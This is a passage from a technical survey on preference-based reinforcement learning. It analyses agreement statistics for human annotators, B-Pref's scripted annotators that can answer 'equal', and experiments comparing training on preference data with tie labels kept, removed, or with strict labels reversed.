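Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, shows how to calculate alpha for any number of annotators, even if some answers are missing. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. If all disagreements count the same, alpha for the invented answers is 0.59. If the answers form an ordered scale from left to right, it is 0.77.

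If "can't tell" counts as a missing answer, alpha can still be calculated from the other annotators' verdicts on the same clips. A researcher who wants to leave out "equal" could treat it the same way. This would keep disagreements between "left" and "right" that masking the whole pair would discard.

| Measure for the invented answers | Value | "Equal" against a strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 74% | Disagreement |
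| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | Disagreement |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.69 | Half a disagreement |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.77 | A quarter of a disagreement |
| Masked agreement | 94% | Dropped |
| Cohen's kappa after masking | 0.89 | Dropped |
| Forced choice with coin flips, expected agreement | 82% | Matches half the time |
| Forced choice with coin flips, kappa | 0.64 | Matches half the time |

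The last two rows assume that the annotators had no "equal" button and flipped a coin whenever they would have used it. They would still agree on 68 pairs and would match by chance on half of the other 28, for a total of 82. Raw agreement and kappa would both rise, so a forced-choice study can report higher agreement than one with an "equal" button even if its annotators are no better at judging the clips. The 82% would be an underestimate if annotators followed hunches instead of flipping coins and their hunches tended to match.

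Correcting for chance does not undo the selection caused by masking, either. Kappa rises from 0.59 to 0.89 because masking removes the difficult pairs. *ReFigBench* (2026) found a large difference in real data when it compared an automated judge with people assessing reconstructed scientific figures. The judge matched 72.4% of people's strict preferences. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, and Cohen's kappa was at most 0.28. Agreement fell partly because people often called ties, while the judge rarely gave equal scores.

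Verbal grades for kappa need similar caution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. The invented answers exceed 0.6 with weighted kappa but not with ordinary kappa. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that such thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores from different coefficients are not always comparable.

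### Why close pairs must have low agreement

Some disagreement comes from the pairs themselves. Suppose that each annotator must choose a clip and independently picks clip A with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick A or both pick B:

$$P(\text{two agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At p = 0.6, this is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. People favour clip A by three to two, yet any two of them agree hardly more often than two coin flips would. For three annotators, the chance of a unanimous answer is

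$$P(\text{three agree}) = p^3 + (1-p)^3 = 1 - 3p(1-p)$$

which is 0.28 at p = 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model links p to the difference in total reward, so it also predicts how agreement should rise as clips move apart:

| Gap in total reward | Chance of picking the better clip | Two annotators agree | Three annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 52% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 61% | 41% |
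| 2 | 0.88 | 79% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 96% | 95% |

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) uses the two-person formula to set a human benchmark for comparisons of distorted images. A program can beat that benchmark by always predicting the more popular answer. If 60% of people choose that answer (p = 0.6), the program would match 60% of individual answers, while another person would match 52% on average. A reward model that agrees with annotators more often than they agree with one another is therefore not necessarily suspicious.

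Agreement therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs. If they send annotators the pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, they should expect lower agreement than with randomly chosen pairs, even from the same people. *ReFigBench* shows this pattern for its automated judge, which agreed with people about half the time when its scores differed by less than two points and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten.

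Low agreement on a pair may mean that the annotators were guessing or that they have different standards. Showing some pairs to the same annotator twice can distinguish the two cases, because someone who guesses will often change their answer.

One might expect an "equal" button to solve the problem by giving annotators something to agree on. It does so only if most of them use it. Suppose a share q of annotators answer "equal" on a perfectly balanced pair and the rest split evenly between the clips. The chance that two annotators agree is then

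$$q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2$$

which is below the 50% of forced choice unless q exceeds two thirds. At the 60% rate of "Can't decide" answers on the closest pairs in the four-legged robot experiment, two participants would have agreed about 44% of the time, if all of them were equally likely to give that answer. A small drop in raw agreement after the introduction of an "equal" button is therefore to be expected, and it doesn't mean that the labels have become worse.

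### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often they use each answer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares two sets of answers with 85% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.70 when both categories are about equally common, but 0.32 when one annotator puts 85% of the items in one category and the other puts 90% in that same category.

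"Equal" may well be the most common answer for clips, especially early in training, when most behaviour is equally bad. Suppose two annotators each call 95% of pairs equal. They would agree on 90.5% of pairs by chance, so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is about −0.05. Out of 100 pairs, both annotators answered "equal" on 90, and only one of them saw a difference on each of the other ten.

Statisticians call this a paradox and have proposed alternatives to kappa. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.89 for the same answers, and the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend, gives 0.895. For reward learning, however, the low kappa is a useful warning, because only strict answers show which behaviour is better, and the annotators agreed on none of them. The 90% figure and the kappa are both correct, and readers need both to interpret the annotators'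 answers.

Kappa can also be respectable when agreement is high and one answer is common. In *VINCIE-NExT*, 90.4% agreement corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.721, which implies about 66% agreement by chance. With three options, chance agreement is that high only if one answer is far more common than the others, and ties dominated the answers for two of the three qualities people judged. The researchers attribute the lower rate of unanimity partly to the unclear boundary between a tie and a narrow preference.

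A dominant "left" or "right" is easier to prevent. If the newer agent always appeared on the left and was usually better, annotators would mostly answer "left", and kappa would fall. Randomising the sides, as *VINCIE-NExT* did, makes the two strict answers about equally common.

Kappa can also be misleadingly high when annotators have different thresholds for "equal", because using it at different rates lowers the chance rate. In two examples from Shankar and Bangdiwala, both with 60% raw agreement, kappa was 0.13 when the annotators chose the first category 60% and 70% of the time, and 0.26 when they chose it 60% and 30% of the time.

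### Figures to report together

If there are two annotators, the full three-by-three table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every figure in this section from it. If there are more, researchers can publish each annotator's answers for every pair. These data also show how often each person answered "equal" and whether others gave the same answer. In the invented example, when one annotator answered "equal", the other did so only 12 times out of 34, or 35%, compared with 82% for "left" and for "right". *Measuring agreement among several raters* also recommends checking each category separately, since a single coefficient may hide a problem in one of them.

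A short report should give raw agreement, masked agreement with the number of pairs left after masking, and a chance-corrected coefficient with its name and any weights. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that Cohen's kappa is valid only for two fixed annotators who both judge every item. Groups of crowd workers often change during a study, so Krippendorff's alpha will usually suit them better. James also asks for confidence intervals, the frequency of each answer and a description of how annotators were assigned. Researchers comparing clips should also report how they chose the pairs and how many "can't tell" answers they discarded.

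None of these figures measures whether the annotators judged the intended attribute. AlignDiff's instructions defined stride as the greatest distance between the feet, but told workers to mark a falling robot as weaker. Workers who followed that rule would agree even if the falling robot's feet were further apart. Speed and torso height can be checked independently in the simulator. Humanness has no such measurement, so the 86% masked agreement shows only that three people usually judged it the same way on pairs where none answered "equal".

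## B-Pref: scripted annotators that answer "equal"

Human labels can rarely be checked against a true answer, and collecting enough of them to compare many training methods is slow. Researchers therefore often use scripted annotators, many of which follow the design of *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. Earlier scripts usually gave perfect answers. The *B-Pref* script can also answer "equal", discard pairs and make errors, and researchers can switch on each behaviour separately.

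### One pair, line by line

The script has access to the task's true reward. It handles each pair in four steps:

1. *Skip.* If both clips earn less total reward than a skip threshold, the script discards the pair.
2. *Equal.* Otherwise, if the two totals differ by less than the equality threshold, it returns (0.5, 0.5).
3. *Choose.* Otherwise, it picks a clip at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model.
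4. *Slip.* With probability ε, it reverses that choice.

The probability in the third step is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^i_t$$

where H is the number of steps in a clip and r is the true reward. The constant β sets how reliably the script picks the better clip. At β = 0 it flips a coin, and as β grows it stops making errors. A γ below 1 gives later steps more weight, which imitates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended.

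If both thresholds are on, the script discards two clips of a fallen robot before it can label them equal, whereas the 2017 instructions told contractors to expect ties when both pendulums had fallen. The script applies slips last and only to strict answers, so a slip never turns a tie into a strict answer. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) added that kind of error to its own noise test, replacing each tie with a random strict answer with a fixed probability.

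Lee and colleagues compared six annotators:

| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random by the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the Oracle's answers |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips earn little |
| Equal | Calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight (γ = 0.9) |

*B-Pref* changes one habit at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledges that any single habit may not model a person exactly. The design is still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* applies all five departures from the Oracle to every pair. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to users who judge one clip at a time as good or bad, so "equal" becomes a zone of adjustable width around the borderline.

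### A threshold that moves with the agent

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so a fixed threshold would be strict in one task and lax in another. Lee and colleagues instead tied it to the agent's performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

T is the length of an episode (one full attempt at the task), and R_avg is the current agent's average total reward per episode. The product of the last two factors is the average reward in a clip. The Equal annotator therefore calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the agent currently earns on average in a clip of that length. The Skip annotator uses the same formula for its own threshold. *RIME* copied both annotators, including the factor of 0.1.

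In the two locomotion tasks, an episode has 1,000 steps worth at most 1 point each, and a clip has 50 steps. The threshold then grows as follows:

| Agent's average return | Average reward in a clip | Equality threshold | Stoc picks the better clip at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 500 | 25 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 900 | 45 | 4.5 | 99% |

Ties should become more common as the agent improves, because its clips become more alike and the threshold widens. The training program draws pairs from everything the agent has done so far, so early clips can be judged by a later, wider threshold. Once the average return reaches 900, the Equal annotator would answer "equal" for two early clips with totals of 1 and 5, although one earned five times as much.

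### Results with perfect, equal and wrong labels

Lee and colleagues tested two training methods. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without labels, so that early clips are more varied. The program also rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the exploration phase too. The four tasks were walking with a two-legged robot (Walker), walking with a four-legged robot (Quadruped), pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm. The researchers ran each combination ten times and compared the results with those of agents trained on the true reward.

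On hard tasks such as Quadruped, the Equal and Skip annotators produced better agents than the Oracle. Agents often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two annotators that can prefer the worse clip at random.

Lee and colleagues published these results as graphs. *RIME* repeated part of the comparison and reports numerical scores, shown below as means and standard deviations over five runs. It tested PEBBLE, a variant called MRN, and its own method, also called RIME. Walker and Quadruped scores are returns, and Hammer scores are success rates in percent.

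| Task | Method | Oracle | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 |
| Walker | MRN | 914 ± 52 | 943 ± 14 | 920 ± 49 |
| Walker | RIME | 959 ± 3 | 955 ± 1 | 951 ± 16 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 |
| Quadruped | MRN | 683 ± 182 | 667 ± 298 | 653 ± 151 |
| Quadruped | RIME | 678 ± 33 | 784 ± 57 | 756 ± 116 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 37 ± 45 | 53 ± 34 | 55 ± 34 |
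| Hammer | MRN | 67 ± 40 | 44 ± 35 | 52 ± 23 |
| Hammer | RIME | 56 ± 27 | 54 ± 36 | 55 ± 34 |

(In a fourth task, Button Press, nearly every run succeeded with all three annotators.)

PEBBLE's return on Quadruped rose by 20% with equal labels and by 25% with skipped pairs, which agrees with the results in *B-Pref*. But the runs varied so much that the 123-point gain from equal labels is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 99 points. RIME's gain of 106 points on the same task is more convincing because it is over three times its standard error. Equal labels beat perfect forced labels in five of the nine rows and did worse in the other four, so they may help on some tasks but are not reliably better.

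Wrong labels reduced performance much more clearly. With 10% of the labels reversed, PEBBLE's return on Walker was 749, compared with 877 under the Oracle. With 30% reversed, it was 431, even with twice as many labels. On Button Press, the same error rates lowered the success rate from 100% to 93% and 22%, respectively.

Both groups tried to limit this damage by softening the labels, so that a vote for clip 1 became (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0), while an equal label stayed at (0.5, 0.5). This made little difference. Lee and colleagues say this follows Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 correction changed the prediction instead of the label. A softened label that contradicts a predicted gap of 4 points still pushes with a force of 0.93, compared with 0.24 under the 2017 correction. These tests are therefore weak evidence about whether the 2017 correction works.

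RIME drops labels that are too far from the reward model's prediction and reverses the most extreme ones. It measures distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which puts an equal label on two clips 4 points apart about as far from the prediction as a wrong strict label on two clips 1 point apart. Reversing an equal label has no effect, because it gives both clips the same value. RIME is therefore much less likely to remove or correct a false tie than a false preference.

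### Coin flips and equal labels on the same pair

The gradient of the loss is p − y, where p is the predicted probability that clip 1 wins and y is the first entry of the stored target. This is the push from the earlier tables with its sign reversed.

Suppose the clips are equal and an annotator who must choose between them flips a coin. Then y is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the average gradient is p − 0.5. An equal label gives the same gradient without the variance of 0.25 that each coin flip adds. If n annotators each flip a coin, the average of their labels has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.5 for one label and 0.05 for a hundred.

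Each pair usually has only one label. The training program reuses that label on every pass through the data, so longer training does not average out the noise. The noise averages out only if the reward model treats other pairs as similar enough that their labels also affect its prediction for this one.

Most close pairs are not exactly equal, and here an equal label has a cost. Suppose that an annotator who must choose would pick the better clip with probability q. Measured against q, the expected squared errors of the two kinds of label are

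$$\text{forced choice: } \frac{q(1-q)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{equal label: } \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Forced choice is noisy but correct on average, and its error shrinks as labels accumulate. The equal label has a fixed bias that more labels do not remove. The two errors are the same when q = ½ + 1/(2√(n + 1)):

| Labels averaged | Equal label is closer while the better clip would win less than | Gap in total reward |
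|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% of the time | 1.76 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 55% | 0.20 |

With a single label, "equal" is the better approximation even for pairs on which people would be right four times out of five, but with a hundred labels it is better only for pairs on which they would be right about half the time. An equal button should therefore be most useful to projects with few labels. In a related argument about language models, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) says that the reward model misestimates how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another if they can't call ties.

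*B-Pref* tests only indirectly whether random answers on close pairs are worse for training than equal labels. Stoc makes most of its errors on close pairs, and agents trained with it did worse than agents trained with Equal. But Stoc also errs on pairs that Equal would label correctly. When the agent's average return is 100, two clips whose totals differ by 1 point are twice as far apart as the equality threshold, yet Stoc picks the worse one 27% of the time. A cleaner test would use the script from *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues), which gives random strict answers only when the two returns are nearly identical. Training one agent on those answers and another on equal labels, with the same threshold, would isolate the effect of the random answers.

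### Why "equal" might beat a perfect annotator

Equal did better than the Oracle on Quadruped. Less noise cannot explain this, because the Oracle makes no errors. One possible explanation is that forcing a choice exaggerates small differences, even when the choice is correct.

The Oracle gives the same label, (1, 0), whether clip 1 is better by 0.01 points or by 40. With y = 1, the gradient p − 1 is negative at every finite gap, so the label always pushes the totals further apart, though more weakly as the gap grows. Lee and colleagues limited the predicted reward to between −1 and 1 per step, but the totals for two 50-step clips can still be 100 points apart. The agent may then learn to pursue a trivial difference. An equal label prevents this by pulling the totals together. Equal labels also give a little information about size, since they mark some differences as smaller than others. *B-Pref*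 did not test this explanation.

The success of the Skip annotator suggests a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues describe it as skipping pairs with "similar behaviors", but their algorithm skips pairs in which both clips earn little. Rewards in these tasks are never negative, so if both totals are below the threshold, the difference between them must be too. At the same average return, Equal would therefore call every pair that Skip discards a tie. Neither annotator gives a strict label to two very poor clips, whereas on Quadruped the Oracle may have used many of its labels to rank clips in which the agent was only floundering.

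If that is why agents did better, the equal label may have contributed little, because a discarded pair does not bring any totals closer together. Skip also achieved its result with fewer labels, since the algorithm doesn't replace the pairs it discards. A script that discarded all close pairs, good and bad, would help distinguish between the two explanations, but *B-Pref* did not include one.

The benchmark also bears on the 2017 warning that ties are useful only while they are not too common. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs, using the Equal annotator on Quadruped with a budget of 2,000 labels. The methods that chose pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced more ties and better agents than the others. The researchers think that uncertain pairs are more informative. A large share of ties therefore does not necessarily mean wasted effort, although the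 improvement may have come from the remaining strict labels.

### What a wide threshold erases

Equal labels also teach the reward model that every difference below the threshold is zero, unless other pairs correct it.

Take four clips of a robot arm with true totals of 100 (A), 106 (B), 114 (C) and 135 (D). The table shows the labels they get with a narrow threshold of 12.5 and a wide one of 25:

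| Pair | Difference | Threshold 12.5 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | Equal | Equal |
| B and C | 8 | Equal | Equal |
| A and C | 14 | C is better | Equal |
| C and D | 21 | D is better | Equal |
| B and D | 29 | D is better | D is better |
| A and D | 35 | D is better | D is better |

With the narrow threshold, the reward model can recover the whole order. A and B are labelled equal, but C beats A and only ties with B, so B must lie between A and C. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts B 0.76 above A and C 0.76 above B, while D's total grows without limit because D wins all its comparisons. With the wide threshold, A and B have the same results against C and D, so the labels can't distinguish them. The best fit gives A and B totals of 0, C 0.57 and D 1.82, so an agent trained on this model has no reason to prefer B to A.

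Choi and colleagues varied the threshold in an experiment with robot arms. Their method, LiRE, places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there. With 500 labels and a threshold of 12.5, agents trained with LiRE pressed a button successfully 67% of the time, compared with 37% when the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on independent pairs. LiRE did better with smaller thresholds and lost its advantage at a threshold of 25.

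LiRE is unusually sensitive to ties, because a clip that ties with one member of a group joins the whole group. Suppose B ties with both A and C, but C beats A. If B is compared with A first, it joins A's group and ranks below C. Ties would probably do less damage with independent pairs. But the threshold values are realistic. Choi and colleagues chose 12.5 because the formula in *B-Pref* gives that threshold for a mediocre agent that earns 5 of the 10 available points per step. For an agent that earns all 10, the formula gives 25, so the adaptive threshold is largest when the agent is nearly perfect and has only small improvements left to learn.

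In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues discarded pairs that differed by less than 50% or 70% of the average reward in a clip, compared with 10% in *B-Pref*. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% had mixed effects. The success rate of OPRL, an existing method, fell from 73% to 47% in opening a drawer and rose from 57% to 63% in turning a dial, though the rise was well within the variation between runs. CLARIFY's own success rate fell from 68% to 60% in sweeping an object into a target area and barely changed in turning a dial. For several tasks, the researchers had also switched to better training data to keep all the methods from failing with this annotator. Such high thresholds presumably left too few usable pairs in the original data.

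### Scripts and people

A scripted annotator's threshold for answering "equal" is based on true reward, while a person's is based on what the video shows. The Equal annotator calls two clips a tie if they earn the same reward, however different they look, and it can pick the better clip even when the camera angle hides the difference. A person might well prefer one clip in the first case and answer "equal" in the second.

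Mu, Hu and colleagues checked their script against human answers on pairs with large, medium and small differences in reward (300, 100 and 10 points in two robot-arm tasks). As the difference grew, people answered more of the pairs and matched the true reward more often. This supports a threshold based on reward, but the labellers were the authors themselves, who knew the tasks. Their instructions also ranked the components of the task's reward. In the dial task, the first criterion was how accurately the arm reached the dial, followed by how well the gripper had closed and how near the arm was to its target position. People without such instructions would probably follow the reward less closely. In *RIME*, five students from unrelated fields judged a robot's backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, four times the error rate of the Mistake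 annotator.

A person's threshold is also less sharp than the script's. In the four-legged robot experiment, people did not always choose "Can't decide" even on the closest pairs, and they chose it gradually less often as the difference grew. The script's threshold also becomes nine times wider as the agent's return rises from 100 to 900, and there is no obvious reason why a person's should. People tend to notice relative differences more than absolute ones, which would justify some widening, but practice might narrow the threshold.

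Scripts could behave more like human annotators if their errors depended on what is visible in the clips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each pair its own probability of a reversed label, which can be high because the clips are similar or because an important detail is hard to notice. Such a script can get a pair wrong even when the difference in reward is large.

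Two copies of Equal with the same threshold would always give the same answer, but copies with different thresholds can disagree. On the six pairs above, scripts with thresholds of 12.5 and 25 give the same answer four times, so raw agreement is 67%. Masking leaves only the two pairs for which neither script answered "equal", and agreement on those is 100%. The two scripts would never contradict each other about which clip is better, however many pairs they judged. The speed labels in *AlignDiff* are similar, since nearly all the disagreements apparently involved an "equal" answer. Those annotators may have seen the same differences in speed and disagreed only about how large a difference had to be to count.

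## Human-labelled robot data with equal labels kept or removed

*B-Pref* only simulates people who answer "equal". In 2023, two research groups published labels from real people who could give that answer. A third group later trained agents on these labels with and without the equal ones.

All three groups worked offline, so the agent learns only from a fixed recording of earlier behaviour. People label a small sample of clips, and a model trained on those labels scores the rest. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drew its pairs at random from public recordings, so they did not get harder as training went on. Pairs tend to get harder when they come from an agent that is still learning.

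### Who gave the labels

Kim and colleagues labelled the data themselves because they wanted annotators who knew robotics and the tasks well, and they expected labels from crowd workers to be noisy. They compared clips of about three seconds and labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset. The robots included the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, an ant in a maze and a robot arm. The group also released labels for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure for a running robot called HalfCheetah and for a robot arm in a kitchen.

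Kim and colleagues say that most datasets took ten minutes or less to label. Some of those contained 500 pairs, which leaves at most 1.2 seconds per pair, less than the length of a clip. Either the annotators often answered before the clips had finished or the stated times are wrong.

Annotators who could not decide could choose a neutral option. Neither paper describes a separate "can't tell" button, so, as in *AlignDiff*, this option may also cover confusing clips. Both sets of instructions included tiebreakers. For Hopper and Walker, annotators were to prefer the robot that moved further to the right, unless it was unsteady, and to decide near-ties by the distance moved. Distance was already the main criterion, so this tiebreaker did little to help with close pairs. In the kitchen tasks, annotators were to prefer the robot that completed more of the required tasks in order, then the one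 that completed fewer irrelevant tasks, then the one that was working on another required task.

Even so, "equal" was a common answer. The first version of *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, the paper that later removed these labels, lists its share in eight of the datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | "Equal" | Equal labels | Strict labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 38% | 190 | 310 |
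| Hopper, expert | 100 | 28% | 28 | 72 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 23% | 115 | 385 |
| Walker, expert | 100 | 24% | 24 | 76 |
| Kitchen, partial | 100 | 22% | 22 | 78 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 100 | 24% | 24 | 76 |
| Pen, human | 100 | 35% | 35 | 65 |
| Pen, cloned | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

("Replay" recordings come from the practice of a partly trained agent. "Expert" recordings mix equal amounts of expert and partly trained behaviour.)

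Kim and colleagues also compared their human answers with those of a script that picks the clip with more true reward. They describe the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks" and show the rates only in a chart. An and colleagues give no such rate. The script never answers "equal", so if Kim and colleagues counted every pair, it must have disagreed with people on at least 38% of the Hopper replay pairs. Disagreements caused by "equal" answers don't show which behaviour people value, but others do. In one maze pair, the script preferred the ant closer to the goal, while the person preferred the other ant because the first had flipped over.

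Neither paper reports how often two people gave the same answer to the same pair.

### Four methods and four sets of labels

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* compares four methods, which use equal labels in different ways. It trains agents with each method on four versions of each dataset: the published human labels, the human labels without the equal ones, the human labels with 20% of the strict ones reversed, and labels from a script. It runs every combination with eight random seeds.

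**Preference Transformer**, by Kim and colleagues, uses a reward model that scores each step in light of the steps before it and learns how much each step matters to the verdict. It compares weighted averages of the scores instead of plain sums. Equal labels have the usual target of 0.5.

**Preference Transformer with denoising** ignores up to 30% of the pairs at each training step, choosing those with the largest loss. This is meant to remove wrong labels, but it probably removes many equal labels too, because the loss on an equal label is never below 0.69, while the loss on a correctly predicted strict label always is.

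DPPO, the method of An and colleagues, trains an agent without a reward model. It first trains a network to predict which of two clips people would prefer, with 0.5 as the target for equal pairs. The network then labels new pairs from the recording, and the agent learns to act more like the preferred clip than the other. Any prediction above 0.5 counts as a full preference, so 0.51 has the same effect as 0.99. As a result, the agent itself never learns from a tie.

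DPPO also creates its own ties. An and colleagues noticed that the predictions could vary greatly between two almost identical clips, so they take overlapping clips from the same recording and penalise the network by the squared distance between its prediction and 0.5. These automatic ties remain when the human-labelled ties are removed.

**SARA**, the new method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, puts every clip that won a comparison into a preferred set and every clip that lost into a non-preferred set. If the annotator answered "equal", both clips go into both sets.

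### How SARA's treatment differs from a target of 0.5

SARA trains an encoder, a network that turns clips into vectors. At each pass through the data, it divides each set at random into two subsets and summarises each subset as one vector. Training makes the two preferred vectors point in similar directions and away from the non-preferred ones. The reward at step t is then

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*)$$

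where z_t represents the agent's behaviour up to that step and z_p* represents the whole preferred set.

A target of 0.5 pulls the totals of two particular clips together, and other comparisons determine whether both totals should be high or low. If two excellent clips tie and one of them beats a third clip, both should end up with high totals. SARA does not record which clips formed a pair, so nothing in its training pushes the scores of tied clips together. Tied clips enter both sets, whether they show excellent behaviour or a fallen robot. This makes the sets harder to tell apart, and the encoder has to learn to ignore what they share.

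The overlap can be large. If a share e of the pairs are equal, the fraction of the preferred set that also belongs to the non-preferred set is

$$\frac{2e}{1+e}$$

For Hopper replay, where 38% of pairs are equal, 380 of the 690 clips in each set (55%) are also in the other. Yet SARA scored 84.68 with the equal pairs and 84.43 without them, so the encoder apparently learned to ignore the overlap. If all pairs were equal, the two sets would be identical and SARA would have nothing to learn.

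### Removing equal labels and reversing strict ones

The table shows average scores with standard deviations. A score of 0 corresponds to a random agent and 100 to an expert.

| Method and dataset | Equal labels kept | Equal labels removed | 20% of strict labels reversed | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference Transformer** | | | | |
| Hopper, replay | 74.48 ± 21.3 | 86.67 ± 4.7 | 49.77 ± 25.7 | 38.43 ± 19.8 |
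| Hopper, expert | 89.64 ± 28.3 | 59.90 ± 46.2 | 68.14 ± 36.2 | 63.03 ± 34.5 |
| Walker, replay | 74.43 ± 8.0 | 75.14 ± 3.9 | 71.73 ± 10.7 | 76.69 ± 14.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 59.45 ± 15.6 | 61.64 ± 15.0 | 58.55 ± 18.6 | 68.32 ± 12.2 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 53.32 ± 9.8 | 50.66 ± 13.8 | 44.65 ± 16.9 | 47.58 ± 18.2 |
| **With denoising** | | | | |
| Hopper, replay | 80.24 ± 16.1 | 83.06 ± 8.8 | 62.87 ± 24.0 | 70.55 ± 33.8 |
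| Hopper, expert | 71.33 ± 40.6 | 74.53 ± 41.7 | 79.02 ± 21.0 | 86.96 ± 35.9 |
| Walker, replay | 75.68 ± 8.3 | 76.69 ± 6.5 | 74.42 ± 12.6 | 76.40 ± 11.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 61.68 ± 15.2 | 60.78 ± 15.1 | 60.55 ± 16.7 | 62.58 ± 20.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 53.48 ± 9.7 | 52.11 ± 12.5 | 41.60 ± 20.5 | 49.10 ± 14.3 |
| **DPPO** | | | | |
| Hopper, replay | 68.98 ± 18.4 | 70.18 ± 19.9 | 68.67 ± 19.8 | 32.75 ± 22.6 |
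| Hopper, expert | 108.09 ± 10.8 | 108.88 ± 9.5 | 28.92 ± 29.1 | 102.19 ± 24.4 |
| Walker, replay | 47.21 ± 28.0 | 47.87 ± 27.6 | 41.00 ± 26.8 | 52.27 ± 24.7 |
| Kitchen, partial | 40.39 ± 18.9 | 39.77 ± 18.9 | 38.44 ± 19.3 | 38.28 ± 18.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 43.63 ± 17.9 | 45.35 ± 17.9 | 46.05 ± 18.4 | 44.77 ± 17.8 |
| **SARA** | | | | |
| Hopper, replay | 84.68 ± 3.1 | 84.43 ± 4.3 | 82.94 ± 5.8 | 87.43 ± 8.4 |
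| Hopper, expert | 80.45 ± 48.1 | 80.93 ± 43.9 | 85.16 ± 17.0 | 96.43 ± 27.9 |
| Walker, replay | 78.21 ± 5.8 | 78.21 ± 5.8 | 76.29 ± 13.2 | 76.51 ± 6.4 |
| Kitchen, partial | 64.84 ± 13.2 | 63.79 ± 14.6 | 64.18 ± 15.4 | 56.05 ± 20.9 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 50.51 ± 6.4 | 51.80 ± 7.2 | 49.02 ± 13.5 | 49.84 ± 11.2 |

(On Walker expert, all sixteen averages were between 108 and 111. On the two pen datasets, the standard deviations exceeded 60, too large to show an effect of either change.)

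Reversing labels hurt performance much more than removing equal labels. Preference Transformer's score on Hopper replay fell from 74.48 to 49.77 after the researchers reversed about 62 of the 500 labels. DPPO's score on Hopper expert fell from 108.09 to 28.92 after they reversed about 14 of the 100 labels. They removed far more labels than they reversed, 190 equal labels from Hopper replay and 28 from Hopper expert, yet Preference Transformer's score on Hopper replay rose and DPPO's score on Hopper expert barely changed.

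The next table gives the change in score, averaged over the five datasets above and Walker expert, with the range in brackets:

| Method | Equal labels removed | 20% of strict labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | −2.8 (−29.7 to +12.2) | −9.8 (−24.7 to −0.4) |
| With denoising | +0.7 (−1.4 to +3.2) | −4.1 (−17.4 to +7.7) |
| DPPO | +0.6 (−0.6 to +1.7) | −14.2 (−79.2 to +2.4) |
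| SARA | +0.2 (−1.1 to +1.3) | −0.2 (−1.9 to +4.7) |

Reversing labels lowered 19 of the 24 scores. Removing equal labels raised 15, lowered 8 and left one unchanged, and 22 of the 24 scores moved by no more than 3.2 points. The other two were for Preference Transformer on Hopper, where the score rose 12.2 points on replay and fell 29.7 on expert.

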